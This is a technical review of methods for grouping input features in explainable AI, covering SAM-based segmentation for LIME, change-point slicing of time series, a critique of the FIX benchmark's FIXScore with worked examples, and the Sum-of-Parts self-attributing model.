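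Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, replaced LIME's superpixels with SAM's masks. No user has to click, because the program places a grid of 32 by 32 points on the image and requests masks for all of them. The resulting masks overlap (a shirt lies inside a person) and leave gaps, whereas LIME needs every pixel in exactly one part. The program therefore does the following:

1. It discards masks smaller than 500 pixels.
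2. It arranges the others in a tree, with the shirt below the person, based on how much of the smaller mask lies inside the larger one.
3. It keeps the masks at the top level.
4. It gives each leftover area to the nearest piece, whatever that area shows.

After LIME scores these pieces, the user can split the most important ones into their parts and score again, for example to see which part of a car mattered.

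SAM is far more likely than a superpixel method to return a whole object as one piece. But Knab and colleagues warn that SAM may do worse than the older methods where finding the right features takes specialist knowledge. Among the segmenters in the FIX benchmark, SAM scored highest on the surgical images, while Quickshift scored highest on the X-rays.

### Asking for a structure by name

SAM does not name the pieces it produces. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model of the same name that accepts a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and returns a mask for every matching object. The model scored 54.1 out of 100 on the main part of the paper's benchmark, compared with 72.8 for human annotators and 24.6 for the best earlier system. The score combines the quality of the masks with how reliably the model detects whether the object is in the image.

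A surgeon could in principle type "liver" and "gallbladder" and get labelled expert features without drawing anything. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of SAM3 for Prompt-Driven Surgical Concept Segmentation*, tested this on four clips of gallbladder operations. They also fine-tuned SAM 3 on outlined surgical images, adjusting less than 1 per cent of its parameters. The table gives the IoU in per cent, with two figures for prompts they tested on two clips.

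| Prompt | SAM 3 | SAM 3 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Liver | 92.6 and 92.5 | 96.9 and 97.3 |
| L-hook electrocautery (a cutting tool) | 63.2 | 94.5 |
| Grasper | 30.3 and 5.9 | 90.5 and 86.6 |
| Abdominal wall | 27.1 | 98.1 |
| Fat | 1.2 | 83.5 |

The original model segments the liver very well but fails almost completely on fat. *More than Segmentation* (2025) likewise found that SAM 3 performed poorly in robotic surgery when the prompt was the name of an instrument. Fine-tuning fixed most of this, but it requires expert outlines, which prompting was supposed to make unnecessary. The results after fine-tuning are also probably somewhat inflated, because three of the four test clips appear, from their numbering, to come from the same operation, and other clips of that operation may well have been in the training data.

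Medical training alone does not make a model reliable. *Medical SAM3* (2026) reports that retraining all of SAM 3's parameters on medical images roughly doubled its accuracy on retinal blood vessels. But the retrained model's scores for the liver stayed below 9 per cent on the clips that Liu and colleagues used.

The most accurate results for CT scans come from *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (2026). Xie, Li and colleagues developed and tested its model, HoloCT, on a collection of 195,921 scans. They report the *Dice* score, which is twice the overlap of two masks divided by the sum of their sizes, and is never lower than the IoU. For example, two masks of 1,000 and 1,200 pixels that share 800 have an IoU of 0.57 and a Dice score of 0.73.

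HoloCT's average Dice was 0.816 for 272 kinds of structure and lesion in test scans from the datasets it was trained on. In new datasets, the average was 0.658 for familiar kinds and 0.414 for unfamiliar ones. It was lowest, at 0.291, when the prompt was a radiologist's description of a finding in the chest. For a single mask, that Dice would mean an IoU of about 0.17. The strongest competitor, VoxTell, reached 0.259 on these prompts.

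### Knowing what to ask for

Prompting replaces the difficulty of drawing a feature with that of naming it in words the model can use. *OPTED* (2026) describes using SAM 3 to crop photographs of eyes for research on trachoma, an infection of the eyelid. The prompt "conjunctiva", the correct term for the membrane being cropped, produced no masks. "Inner surface of eyelid with red tissue" worked, probably because SAM 3 had mostly learned from plain descriptions of what things look like. The researchers chose this phrase from several, mainly by the model's own confidence and the area of the masks, so the choice doesn't show how well the masks match an ophthalmologist's outline.

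An empty result is also hard to interpret. SAM 3 multiplies the score of every candidate mask by its estimated probability that the object is present, so a low estimate can rule out all of them. If it returns nothing for "conjunctiva", the user can't tell whether the membrane is out of view or the model failed to match the word to it. Even when SAM 3 returns a mask, the phrase may have more than one reasonable meaning. Carion and colleagues give the example of "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. Because of this ambiguity, they collected three annotations for each phrase in part of their benchmark.

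*MedSAM3* (2025) adds a language model to handle requests that are too complex for a short phrase, but someone still has to think of the feature to request. Nobody would have typed "identification code" for the scanned invoices and budgets before suspecting that the classifier relied on such codes. A segmenter that divides up the whole page can isolate the code without anyone asking for it.

SAM 3 also accepts a box around one example and then finds similar objects in the same image. In a simulation where boxes were added around missed objects and false detections, three boxes raised the score by 21.6 points over text alone. Boxes suit experts who recognise a feature but can't describe it, though they bring back some manual work on every image.

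### Words, phrases and sentences

Text already contains boundaries where it can be cut. Jin and colleagues compare words, phrases and sentences, defining a phrase as the text between two punctuation marks. Words are the most flexible and lose the most context. Sentences keep the context but often mix things that a psychologist would separate, as in "Thanks for the quick reply, but your edit was careless."

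Punctuation is a poor guide to meaning, so phrases cut at punctuation marks are a weaker compromise than they seem. Cutting "The nurse did not, to my surprise, complain" at the commas gives "The nurse did not", "to my surprise" and "complain". An explanation could then mark "complain" as evidence of a bad mood, although the nurse did not complain. Reddit comments without punctuation have the opposite problem, since each whole comment becomes one phrase.

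Cutting a text into contiguous pieces can't isolate some useful groups, because their words aren't next to each other. Jin and colleagues give the example of a Reddit comment that calls a stunt perhaps the most dangerous its writer has ever seen and warns that after one small mistake "you die". One of the groups they list as well aligned with the emotion criteria contains only "dangerous" and "die", which have twelve other words between them. A program can find such groups by clustering the words' embeddings, since words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Jin and colleagues do this with BERTopic, which normally sorts documents into topics.

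Clustering also has trouble with negation. "Not" and "complain" are dissimilar words, so they will usually end up in different clusters, even when they are next to each other in the sentence. Opposites such as "polite" and "rude" may share a cluster because people use them in similar contexts.

### Slices and change points

The usual approach for time series is to cut the readings into slices of equal length, but this can split an event between slices. For example, if a series has ten readings and an event lasts from step 5 to step 8, slices of five readings put step 5 in the first slice and steps 6 to 8 in the second.

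- The first slice shares only step 5 with the event, and together they cover steps 1 to 8. The IoU is 1/8.
- The second slice shares steps 6, 7 and 8, and together they cover steps 5 to 10. The IoU is 3/6, or 1/2.

Joining the slices doesn't help, because the event then makes up 4 of 10 steps and the IoU falls to 0.4. Slices of four steps would by chance have matched the event exactly.

*Change-point* methods look for the places where a series starts to behave differently. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compares seven of them with cutting the series into equal slices. One of the simplest is *binary segmentation*. It splits the series at the point that most reduces a cost function, often the total distance of the readings from the median of their piece. It then splits the pieces the same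 way until it has as many change points as the user asked for.

Suppose the ten readings are 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0. The median of the whole series is 0, so the cost is 4 × 3 = 12. A split after step 4 leaves a cost of 0 on the left and 2 × 3 = 6 on the right, where the median is 3 and two readings are 0. Any other first split leaves a total of at least 9. A second split, after step 8, brings the total to 0. The middle piece then matches the event exactly, with an IoU of 1.

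Bottom-up segmentation starts with many short pieces and merges neighbours. ClaSP trains a classifier at each candidate split point to tell the stretches before it from those after it, and a split is good if the classifier succeeds.

Real data are harder to divide than this example. The user may not know how many changes to ask for, and a supernova that fades over weeks has no single step where it stops. When a series has several channels, such as the sensors on a machine, the program also has to decide which channels belong together. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) proposes grouping channels that depend on one another and also dividing time into segments.

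### Merging pieces that look alike

If an organ is in several pieces, a program can try to put it back together. Jin and colleagues do this with *k-means*, the procedure that SLIC applies to pixels, but they apply it to whole pieces. For images, they first cut with Quickshift. A neural network trained on ordinary photographs, ResNet-18, then turns each piece into a list of numbers $v_j$ that describes its appearance. For time series, the readings in a slice serve as the list. K-means sorts the $m$ pieces into $k$ clusters so as to make

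$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert v_j-\mu_{c(j)}\rVert^2$$

as small as it can, where $c(j)$ is the cluster of piece $j$ and $\mu_{c(j)}$ is the average of that cluster. All the pieces in a cluster become one feature group.

Suppose $k$ is 2 and a single number describes each piece, with values of 0.80 and 0.78 for two pieces of liver and 0.34 and 0.30 for two pieces of gallbladder. The program happens to start with both centres in the liver, at 0.80 and 0.78. It assigns the 0.80 piece to the first centre and the other three to the second, which then moves to their average, 0.47. The 0.78 piece is now closer to the first centre, so the program reassigns it. The centres settle at 0.79 and 0.32, with one organ in each group.

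K-means can group pieces that don't touch, so it can rejoin a liver that an instrument divides in the image. For the same reason, it may merge the left and right lungs, which Jin and colleagues count as separate expert features. The user also has to choose the number of clusters, $k$. K-means can't fix a superpixel that covers parts of two organs, because it assigns the whole superpixel to one cluster. Even so, clustered slices of the supernova curves scored 0.26 on the FIX benchmark, compared with at most 0.06 for unclustered slices.

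### How much the cut changes an explanation

Several studies have kept the model and the attribution method fixed and changed only the segmentation. Pihlgren and Främling's figures allow such a comparison for 1,000 photographs and three networks. They hide each image bit by bit, once from the least important areas and once from the most important, and measure the difference in the model's average confidence between the two. With a grid of 49 squares, four attribution formulas scored between 14.6 and 15.8 per cent. Replacing the grid with about 49 SLIC superpixels added between 2.2 and 2.9 points to each formula's score, more than the largest difference between the formulas.

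Knab and colleagues compared SAM with four superpixel methods on 100 photographs, with each method set to produce about 21 pieces per image. When they removed the areas that LIME had picked out, the model's prediction changed for 72 images with SAM's pieces and for 33 to 44 with the others. SAM's areas were slightly larger, which may account for part of the gap. But the scores from repeated runs varied by almost the same amount with every method.

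On the scanned documents, where the number of parts did vary, Telnoff and colleagues found that stability fell as they divided the area around the text blocks more finely, from a rank correlation of 0.843 with a 4 by 4 grid to 0.615 with a 30 by 10 grid. Gong and colleagues give a mathematical reason for grouping in a related method, the map of derivatives. They prove that averaging the map within any fixed set of groups, even a meaningless one, never moves it further from the map that a network with unlimited training data would give.

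Faithfulness scores also depend on how the groups treat the background. Telnoff and colleagues start with a blacked-out page, restore its parts in order of importance and average the classifier's confidence along the way. Text blocks scored 0.764 and SLIC 0.374. But when the blank paper around the same text blocks counted as one more part, the score fell to 0.179. Presumably the paper had stayed white before, so the classifier received a fairly normal page from the start. Text blocks plus a 4 by 4 grid for the remaining area give a fairer comparison with SLIC. They scored 0.522, which is still better but by a much smaller margin.

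In medical images, such measures can favour the groups that a doctor would find least useful. Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, explained a model that outlines the spleen and lymph nodes in CT scans. They divided each scan into whole organs, regular blocks, or blocks cut along organ boundaries, then removed the parts in order of importance. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss, the average loss of accuracy was 0.99 for regular blocks, 0.90 for blocks cut along organs and 0.77 for whole organs.

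Brioso and colleagues say this comparison is not entirely fair, because some regular blocks contain the spleen or lymph nodes themselves, and a model can't outline a spleen that has been removed. When they looked instead for what had led the model to mark areas wrongly, the blocks cut along organs did best, with 0.82 against 0.53 for regular blocks. They tested only eight scans and no clinicians judged the results, so the ranking is tentative.

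For time series, the choice of segmentation method seems to matter less. Papadeas and colleagues tested their eight methods with SHAP on five datasets and four classifiers. The method made little difference in most combinations, partly because most of the change-point methods produced segments of nearly equal length. The main exception was a dataset of light curves from stars, where three methods produced very uneven segments. Those three did worse than the others under one version of the test and better under another. Papadeas and colleagues conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method, and that segments of equal length are usually the best choice.

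Segments of unequal length also require a correction. To compare individual readings, a program has to give each one a score based on its segment's score, and many programs copy the segment's score to every reading. Papadeas and colleagues divide it by the segment's length instead. If a segment of 50 readings scores 0.5 and one of 5 readings scores 0.2, copying ranks the long segment's readings first, while dividing ranks them second, with 0.01 each against 0.04 for those in the short segment. Dividing improved the results in most cases and made practically no difference when the segments were equal in length. But the tests measured only how the classifiers reacted to altered readings, so they don't show whether an astronomer would recognise any of the segments.

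## Scoring a set of extracted groups

ExpertAlign scores a single feature group, but a segmenter returns a set of groups, which may overlap or leave some pixels out. To compare two segmenters, a researcher needs one score for each set. Jin and colleagues call their score FIXScore and used it to rank common methods on all six tasks. In several tasks, the ranking depends more on how the formula treats large groups and gaps than on how well a method finds what experts look for.

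### From single groups to a whole set

For one input with $d$ raw features, FIXScore works as follows:

1. Compute ExpertAlign for every group in the set $\hat G$.
2. For each raw feature, average the scores of all the groups that contain it.
3. Give 0 to any raw feature that no group contains.
4. Average the results over all $d$ raw features.

In symbols, let $n_i$ be the number of groups that contain raw feature $i$, and $a_i$ the average from step 2:

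$$a_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{\hat g \text{ contains } i} \text{ExpertAlign}(\hat g, x)$$

If $n_i$ is 0, then $a_i$ is 0. The last step gives

$$\text{FIXScore}(\hat G, x) = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_d}{d}.$$

Suppose an image is a row of ten pixels, and a surgeon has outlined two organs, one covering pixels 1 to 6 and the other pixels 7 to 10. A segmenter returns two groups:

- Pixels 1 to 4 lie inside the larger organ. The IoU is 4/6, or 0.67.
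- Pixels 5 to 8 straddle the boundary and share two pixels with each organ. The IoU is 2/8 with the larger organ and 2/6 with the smaller one. ExpertAlign keeps the higher value, 0.33.

Pixels 1 to 4 therefore get 0.67 each, pixels 5 to 8 get 0.33 each, and pixels 9 and 10 get 0. The total is 4, so the FIXScore is 4/10, or 0.40.

A program that puts all ten pixels into one group scores higher. Its group has an IoU of 6/10 with the larger organ, so every pixel gets 0.6 and the FIXScore is 0.60, although the program hasn't separated any pixels from the others. If the segmenter added pixels 9 and 10 as another group, with an IoU of 2/4, it would still score only 0.50.

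When groups don't overlap, FIXScore is just the average of their ExpertAlign scores, weighted by size:

$$\text{FIXScore}(\hat G, x) = \sum_{\hat g \in \hat G} \frac{|\hat g|}{d}\;\text{ExpertAlign}(\hat g, x)$$

This version makes it easier to see why small pieces score so low. If a segmenter traces an organ perfectly but cuts it into five equal parts, each part has an IoU of 1/5 with the organ, so every pixel of the organ gets 0.2. Merging the organ with a smaller neighbour lowers the score much less, as the 0.60 above shows.

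Weighting by size also gives small structures little influence on the score. If the hepatocystic triangle fills 2 per cent of a surgical image, missing it completely lowers a method's score by only about 0.02, however much surgeons rely on it.

### What a perfect score requires

Jin and colleagues prove that the experts' own masks have a FIXScore of 1, provided that together they cover the whole input. Each mask has an IoU of 1 with itself, so every group scores 1. Every pixel belongs to at least one group, so every pixel's average is 1, and so is the average over pixels.

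The theorem applies only to tasks with outlines, and its condition about coverage matters. Suppose that pixels 7 to 10 in the example are background. The surgeon's single mask now gives 1 to six pixels and 0 to the other four, for a FIXScore of 0.6. The group of all ten pixels also scores 0.6, so the score doesn't distinguish a perfect outline from no outline at all. Any single group that contains the whole organ gets the same score, because the extra pixels it covers exactly offset its lower IoU. With eight pixels, for example, the IoU is 6/8 and the total is 8 × 6/8 = 6.

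Overlapping groups can even score higher than the surgeon's. For example, four groups could each contain the organ and a different one of the four background pixels. Each group has an IoU of 6/7, and every pixel belongs to at least one group, so the FIXScore is 0.86.

The real surgical images may well be like this. The dataset labels each pixel as liver, gallbladder, hepatocystic triangle or background, and Jin and colleagues list only the first three as expert features. If the background doesn't count as a mask, the surgeons' own outlines score less than 1, and a segmenter loses little when its liver group extends into the background. The results table doesn't include the outlines' score, which a reader would need to judge a method's 0.36.

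### Overlapping and repeated groups

Jin and colleagues claim two advantages for FIXScore. One is that it "encourages diversity", because adding an expert feature that doesn't overlap with the existing groups always raises the score. The score does rise, since the pixels the new feature covers previously scored 0. But adding a bad group that doesn't overlap also raises it, as long as the group's ExpertAlign is above 0. The formula therefore encourages methods to cover everything, which isn't the same as finding a variety of useful features.

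The other advantage is that repeating the groups in a perfect set cannot improve its score, because no score can exceed 1. Repetition can, however, raise an imperfect score. For example, a set for the earlier image with two organs might contain an exact mask of the larger organ (score 1) and the group of all ten pixels (score 0.6). Pixels 1 to 6 belong to both groups and get 0.8 each, while pixels 7 to 10 get 0.6 each, so the FIXScore is 0.72. With a second copy of the exact mask, pixels 1 to 6 get (1 + 1 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.87 each, and the FIXScore rises to 0.76. As more copies are added, it approaches 0.84.

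A set can't contain the same mask twice, but a near-copy can also raise the score. Adding pixels 1 to 5 as a third group, with an IoU of 5/6, raises it from 0.72 to about 0.726. In a real image, a copy of a 1,000-pixel organ with one pixel missing would have nearly the same effect as an exact copy. DebugML's claim that the design "prevents near-duplicate groups from inflating the score" is therefore too strong.

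Taking the best score among a pixel's groups instead of the average would solve this problem. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You et al., 2025) does that for written explanations, where one statement may relate to several expert criteria and a weak match with one shouldn't count against it. For masks, however, a program could then get a perfect score by returning every possible group, because some would be right by chance. The average prevents this. For example, adding the group of all ten pixels to the surgeon's two masks lowers the FIXScore from 1 to 0.80.

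### Results for images

Jin and colleagues tested the segmenters, slices and clustering methods from their benchmark alongside two trivial baselines. One puts the whole input into a single group. The other forms random groups, up to about 1.5 times the number of distinct expert features in the input. For a mass map, they estimated 14 such features from the peaks and dips in blurred maps, multiplied by 1.5, and rounded up to 25 groups.

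They also included two methods that use a trained neural network. CRAFT produces maps of the concepts a network has learned, and Archipelago groups segments that interact in their effect on a network's output.

| Method | Gallbladder surgery | Chest X-rays | Mass maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one group | 0.465 | 0.215 | 0.548 |
| Random groups | 0.108 | 0.043 | 0.551 |
| Patches | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.556 |
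| Quickshift | 0.266 | 0.342 | 0.549 |
| Watershed | 0.281 | 0.145 | 0.559 |
| Segment Anything | 0.364 | 0.315 | 0.552 |
| CRAFT | 0.028 | 0.118 | 0.400 |
| Clustering | 0.284 | 0.263 | 0.552 |
| Archipelago | 0.327 | 0.215 | 0.554 |

The researchers estimated the uncertainty of each average by resampling the examples, and the standard deviation is below 0.01 throughout.

In surgery, a single group containing the whole image scores higher than every real method. It scores 0.465 against Segment Anything's 0.364, a difference far too large to be chance. But the formula penalises large groups only lightly. The IoU of the whole image with a structure is the share of the image that the structure fills, so 0.465 only means that the largest mask fills 46.5 per cent of the image on average. A surgeon would surely get more from Segment Anything's pieces than from an undivided image.

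The same leniency explains why random groups score three times as high as patches. Each patch is a square from an 8 by 8 grid, so it covers 1/64 of the image. If it lies inside a structure that fills 46.5 per cent of the image, its IoU is about 0.034, close to the patches' score of 0.033. Random groups score higher because there are fewer of them and each is larger, even though they are scattered pixels that nobody could interpret.

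Jin and colleagues write that Quickshift does better than patches and Watershed in both medical tasks, but in their table, Watershed does slightly better than Quickshift on the surgery task.

The X-ray results are more informative because the largest structure fills only about 22 per cent of the image on average, so a method gains less by putting everything in one group. Quickshift (0.342), Segment Anything (0.315) and clustering (0.263) all clearly beat both trivial baselines. Quickshift's superpixels cover each pixel once, so its score means that the average pixel is in a group whose IoU with the closest structure is about a third. Clustering, which merges those superpixels by k-means, scores lower, perhaps because it joins the two lungs, although merging helped a little in surgery.

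The choice of method makes almost no difference on the mass maps, where eight of the nine scores lie between 0.548 and 0.559. Watershed scores 0.008 higher than random groups. That difference is about four times its uncertainty, so it is probably real, but it is too small to matter to a cosmologist.

The scoring rule leaves hardly any room for improvement here. No group can score more than its share of void and cluster pixels, so the FIXScore for groups that don't overlap can't exceed the share of those pixels in the whole map. A single group covering the whole map scores below this limit only because it mixes voids and clusters. If clusters made up 2 per cent of the void and cluster pixels, the purity of the whole map under the printed formula would be about 0.93, and the limit would be 0.548 / 0.93, or about 0.59. A perfect segmenter would then beat random groups by only 0.04.

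Jin and colleagues suggest that the mass maps behave differently because they resemble topographic surfaces more than photographs, and because voids and clusters don't cover the whole map. The second reason is more consistent with how the score is calculated. CRAFT's low score may also come from incomplete coverage, since any pixel its concept maps leave out gets 0.

### Results for time series and text

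| Method | Supernovae | Politeness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one group | 0.015 | 0.607 | 0.010 |
| Random groups | 0.036 | 0.648 | 0.030 |
| Slices of 5, or single words | 0.034 | 0.685 | 0.118 |
| Slices of 10, or phrases | 0.056 | 0.635 | 0.020 |
| Slices of 15, or sentences | 0.055 | 0.611 | 0.012 |
| Clustering | 0.262 | 0.668 | 0.091 |
| Archipelago | 0.257 | 0.677 | 0.053 |

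The supernova curves show the clearest gain in the benchmark. Clustering scores 0.262, nearly five times the score of the best plain slices and seven times that of random groups. Archipelago scores slightly lower than clustering. Jin and colleagues also conclude that larger slices score higher, but scores rise only when slice size goes from 5 to 10, not from 10 to 15.

The gain is less certain than it looks, for two reasons. First, clustering scored only 0.130 and Archipelago 0.095 in the first version of the paper, while the scores for the slices were the same as in the final version. The final version adds that the clustering uses the raw readings of each slice, so a change in method may account for the difference. Second, the rule gives high scores to flat stretches of a curve. Flat slices look alike, so k-means probably groups them together, and some of the 0.262 may come from periods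 in which nothing happened.

For politeness, random groups score higher than both phrases and sentences, and this reflects the size of the groups more than the psychology of politeness. Jin and colleagues allow up to 40 random groups per message, based on 26 categories of words. Their sample message about the spellchecker has 27 words, so if each word went to one of 40 groups at random, most of the groups in use would contain a single word. Random groups therefore come close to single words, which this rule always favours. The rest of the column also follows group size, with phrases above sentences and sentences above the whole message.

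The emotion scores fall in the same order, but given their mismatch with the printed formula, they can't support a conclusion about any method.

### Do existing methods align poorly with experts?

Jin and colleagues conclude that popular feature-based explanation methods align poorly with expert knowledge and that researchers need new ones. Their results support this for some of the tasks.

The chest X-ray results are the best evidence. The leading method beats the trivial baselines, so the score evidently distinguishes between methods, but an average IoU of a third is low for structures as large as lungs. The supernova results suggest the same, though nobody knows how high a good astronomer's own selection would score. In surgery, no method beats the uncut image, but the formula favors large groups, so this isn't strong evidence against the methods.

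Results on the other three tasks don't support the conclusion. On the mass maps, the methods score close to the maximum possible for any division of the map. For politeness, single words score exactly the maximum possible for that task, so a score of 0.685 can't count as poor. The emotion scores are unreliable.

The conclusion is also worded too broadly for the experiment. Jin and colleagues tested ways of forming groups but did not score the output of LIME or SHAP, although both methods often start from such groups.

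They are more hopeful about clustering and Archipelago, the only methods besides the trivial baselines that they ran on all six tasks. They find that these tend to do better than, or nearly as well as, the best method made for one type of data. "Better" is true only for the supernovae, and on the X-rays clustering is well behind Quickshift. But clustering beats both trivial baselines on every task except surgery, though by only 0.001 on the mass maps. It is the best starting point in the table for a researcher who wants a method that works on any kind of data.

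That comparison counts how often a method beats the baselines, because ExpertAlign measures something different in each task and its scores aren't comparable across tasks. A method that does nothing scores 0.607 on politeness and 0.015 on supernovae, so clustering's 0.262 on supernovae is a much bigger improvement than its 0.668 on politeness. Averaging the six scores would hide this difference.

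With outlines, a researcher could avoid some of these problems by averaging over organs instead of pixels. The score would be the mean, across organs, of the best IoU that any group achieves with each organ. The hepatocystic triangle would count as much as the liver, and spilling into the background would always lower the score. In the ten-pixel image, the groups 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 10 would score (0.67 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.58, while the single group would score (0.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.5, which is the order one would expect. However, useless extra groups would not lower the score, so the measure would need a limit on their number.

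BrachioLab's website for the benchmark offers the datasets and ready-to-use notebooks but no leaderboard. The follow-up by Havaldar and colleagues is about written explanations and doesn't add new methods for extracting masks. Anyone who develops a new method therefore has to compare it mainly with the baselines in the original table, and should include the two trivial ones.

A method could score 1 on every task without explaining anything about a model. FIXScore depends only on the groups and the input, not on the model or its prediction, so a perfect mask of the gallbladder scores 1 whether the model relied on the gallbladder or on a reflection from the lamp. Conversely, a score based on what archivists look for would be close to 0 for the identification codes on the scanned documents, even though the classifier relied on them.

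## Learning the groups together with the prediction

A segmenter forms its groups without reference to the model that makes the prediction. A *self-attributing model* closes this gap by design. It computes its prediction as a weighted sum of terms, and each term comes from one known group of features:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta_i(x)\, h(x_{G_i})$$

Here $x_{G_i}$ is the input with everything outside group $G_i$ removed, $h$ turns what is left into a score, and $\theta_i(x)$ is the weight of that score. The group's contribution, $\alpha_i$, is the score multiplied by its weight. The model adds up these contributions to make its prediction, so they don't have to be estimated afterwards. The model can also learn the groups during training, using only the correct answers as supervision.

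### Why single features are not enough

The simplest self-attributing models put every feature in its own group. They fail even for the review classifier that outputs 1 if "not" and "good" both occur and 0 otherwise.

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure the failure with the *insertion error*. They start from an empty input, put back a subset $S$ of the features, and compare the true change in the output $f^\star$ with the contributions of all groups that lie entirely inside $S$:

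$$\text{InsErr}(S) = \Bigl|\, f^\star(x_S) - f^\star(0) - \sum_{G_i \subseteq S} \alpha_i \,\Bigr|$$

For the review, with contributions $\alpha_1$ for "not" and $\alpha_2$ for "good", there are three cases:

- With only "not" back, the output is still 0, so the error is $|\alpha_1|$.
- With only "good" back, the error is $|\alpha_2|$.
- With both words back, the output is 1 and the error is $|1 - \alpha_1 - \alpha_2|$.

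By the triangle inequality, these errors add up to at least 1 whatever contributions the individual words are given. SHAP assigns each word 0.5, which gives errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Assigning both words 0 gives errors of 0, 0 and 1. A single group containing both words, with a contribution of 1, has no error. Neither word completes the group by itself, so the explanation predicts no change until both are restored.

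For a longer product of features the minimum stays at 1, since contributions of zero go wrong only when every feature is back. You and colleagues therefore prove their lower bound for a sum of two products that share some features:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i \in A \cup B} x_i \;+\; \prod_{i \in B \cup C} x_i$$

Here $A$, $B$ and $C$ are equally large sets that together contain every feature once, so the two products share the features in $B$.

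The smallest possible total error over all subsets can be written as a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Any valid solution of its dual problem then gives a lower bound on the total error of every explanation that scores features one at a time.

The theorem gives no growth rate. You and colleagues solved the program for up to 20 features, fitted an exponential curve, and conjecture that the growth continues. The exponential part of the curve rises by about 22 per cent with each added feature, but the number of subsets doubles, so the average error per subset falls. The average also falls, though much more slowly, in their companion result on *deletion error*, which is measured by removing features from the full input instead. For a single product of 20 features, their fitted curve implies an average error of about 0.18 per subset, which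 is substantial when the output can only be 0 or 1.

They also use the bound to explain why per-feature models predict poorly, but this explanation holds only if the weights are fixed. Their definition allows the weight of "not" to depend on the whole review. A model that set this weight to 1 when "good" is present and to 0 otherwise would classify every review correctly, but its contributions would still have an insertion error of 1. The bound therefore limits how well single features can explain a prediction, but a model can still be accurate.

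Groups remove the limit. You et al. prove that if the terms of a polynomial use $m$ different sets of features, then $m$ groups are enough for zero insertion and deletion error. Each group is one of these sets, and its contribution is the value of the terms that use that set. Building the groups this way requires knowing which features each term combines. Nobody knows this for an image classifier, so the model has to learn the groups during training.

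### How Sum-of-Parts finds its groups

Earlier self-attributing models restricted the groups. BagNet uses square patches of fixed size, and FRESH, designed for text, selects a single subset of the words. Sum-of-Parts learns up to 20 groups for each input and can use almost any trained neural network. For a photograph of a beagle, it works as follows:

1. The raw features are 196 square patches. A copy of the trained network turns each patch into an embedding.
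2. An attention module, which learns how strongly to weight each patch, produces several sets of scores over the patches. In each set, the 20 per cent of patches with the highest scores (about 39) form a mask.
3. The original network, which stays frozen, makes a prediction from each masked image, with all other patches blacked out.
4. A selector gives each prediction a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the formula sets many of them to exactly 0, so a reader has only a few groups to inspect.
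5. The weighted sum of the predictions is the final output.

Suppose three groups score 8, 5 and 1 for "beagle" and have weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The final score is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8, of which 4.8 comes from the first group.

Training uses only the class labels, so no one has to mark the objects in the images. The hard cut-off at 20 per cent makes training difficult because a small change in an attention score usually leaves the mask unchanged, and so gives no signal about whether the change helps. You et al. therefore multiply each group's score during training by the attention on the selected patches minus the attention on the rest. Training then shifts attention towards the patches in a group's mask if the group's prediction helps, and towards other patches, which can then enter the mask, if it hurts. Soft masks would avoid the problem, but a patch dimmed to 5 per cent would still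 pass information to the network.

### What the groups cost in accuracy

You et al. tested the method on ImageNet-S, which contains photographs with outlined objects, on simulated mass maps, and on MultiRC, where a model classifies answers to questions about a passage as correct or incorrect. For comparison, they made ordinary attribution methods self-attributing by keeping the 20 per cent of features that each method scored highest and having the original model predict from those alone. These methods included RISE, which hides random areas, and FullGrad, which uses derivatives.

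| Method | Photos: error | Photos: IoU | Maps: squared error | Maps: purity | Text: error | Text: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.097 | – | 0.009 | – | 0.318 | – |
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.267 | 0.630 | 0.025 | 0.647 | 0.366 | 0.176 |
| SHAP | 0.306 | 0.391 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.455 | 0.135 |
| LIME | 0.327 | 0.360 | 0.049 | 0.375 | 0.475 | 0.177 |
| FullGrad | 0.448 | 0.511 | 0.036 | 0.529 | 0.396 | 0.107 |
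| RISE | 0.732 | 0.131 | 0.036 | 0.342 | 0.366 | 0.150 |
| FRESH | 0.537 | 0.464 | – | – | 0.386 | 0.176 |

Sum-of-Parts does best among the self-attributing methods on photographs, but it misclassifies about 27 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent for the original network. On the maps, the squared error nearly triples. A hospital is unlikely to accept that loss of accuracy for an explanation, though a scientist studying what a model can learn from a map might. On text the loss is smaller, but Sum-of-Parts only ties with RISE for the lowest error, and its IoU with the passages people marked as relevant is the same as FRESH's and almost the same as LIME's.

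The comparison also favours Sum-of-Parts because it can combine up to 20 groups, while each converted method has only one. Accuracy on the photographs levelled off at five groups. With two groups, the error was 6 percentage points higher, at roughly 0.33, which is slightly worse than SHAP's with a single group. Much of the advantage thus seems to come from having more groups, as the theory predicts, rather than better ones.

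The reported IoU of 0.630 is probably the share of a group that lies on the object, which is a different measure. For example, a group that covers 20 per cent of the picture and lies inside an object filling 40 per cent has a share of 1 but an IoU of only 0.5. You and colleagues report elsewhere that the share is 64.9 per cent when the prediction is right and 57.3 per cent when it is wrong. Weighted by how often the model is right, the average is 62.9 per cent, almost exactly the reported IoU. The formula in the appendix matches neither measure, since it subtracts the IoU from 1. The ranking of the methods may well be right, but the figure is not safe to compare with IoUs from other work.

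### Does the mask give away the answer?

A learned mask, unlike a superpixel, could in principle encode the class in its shape. The attention module receives the whole image, so it could recognise the beagle itself and choose a mask whose shape stands for "beagle". The weights would then not show which parts of the dog mattered.

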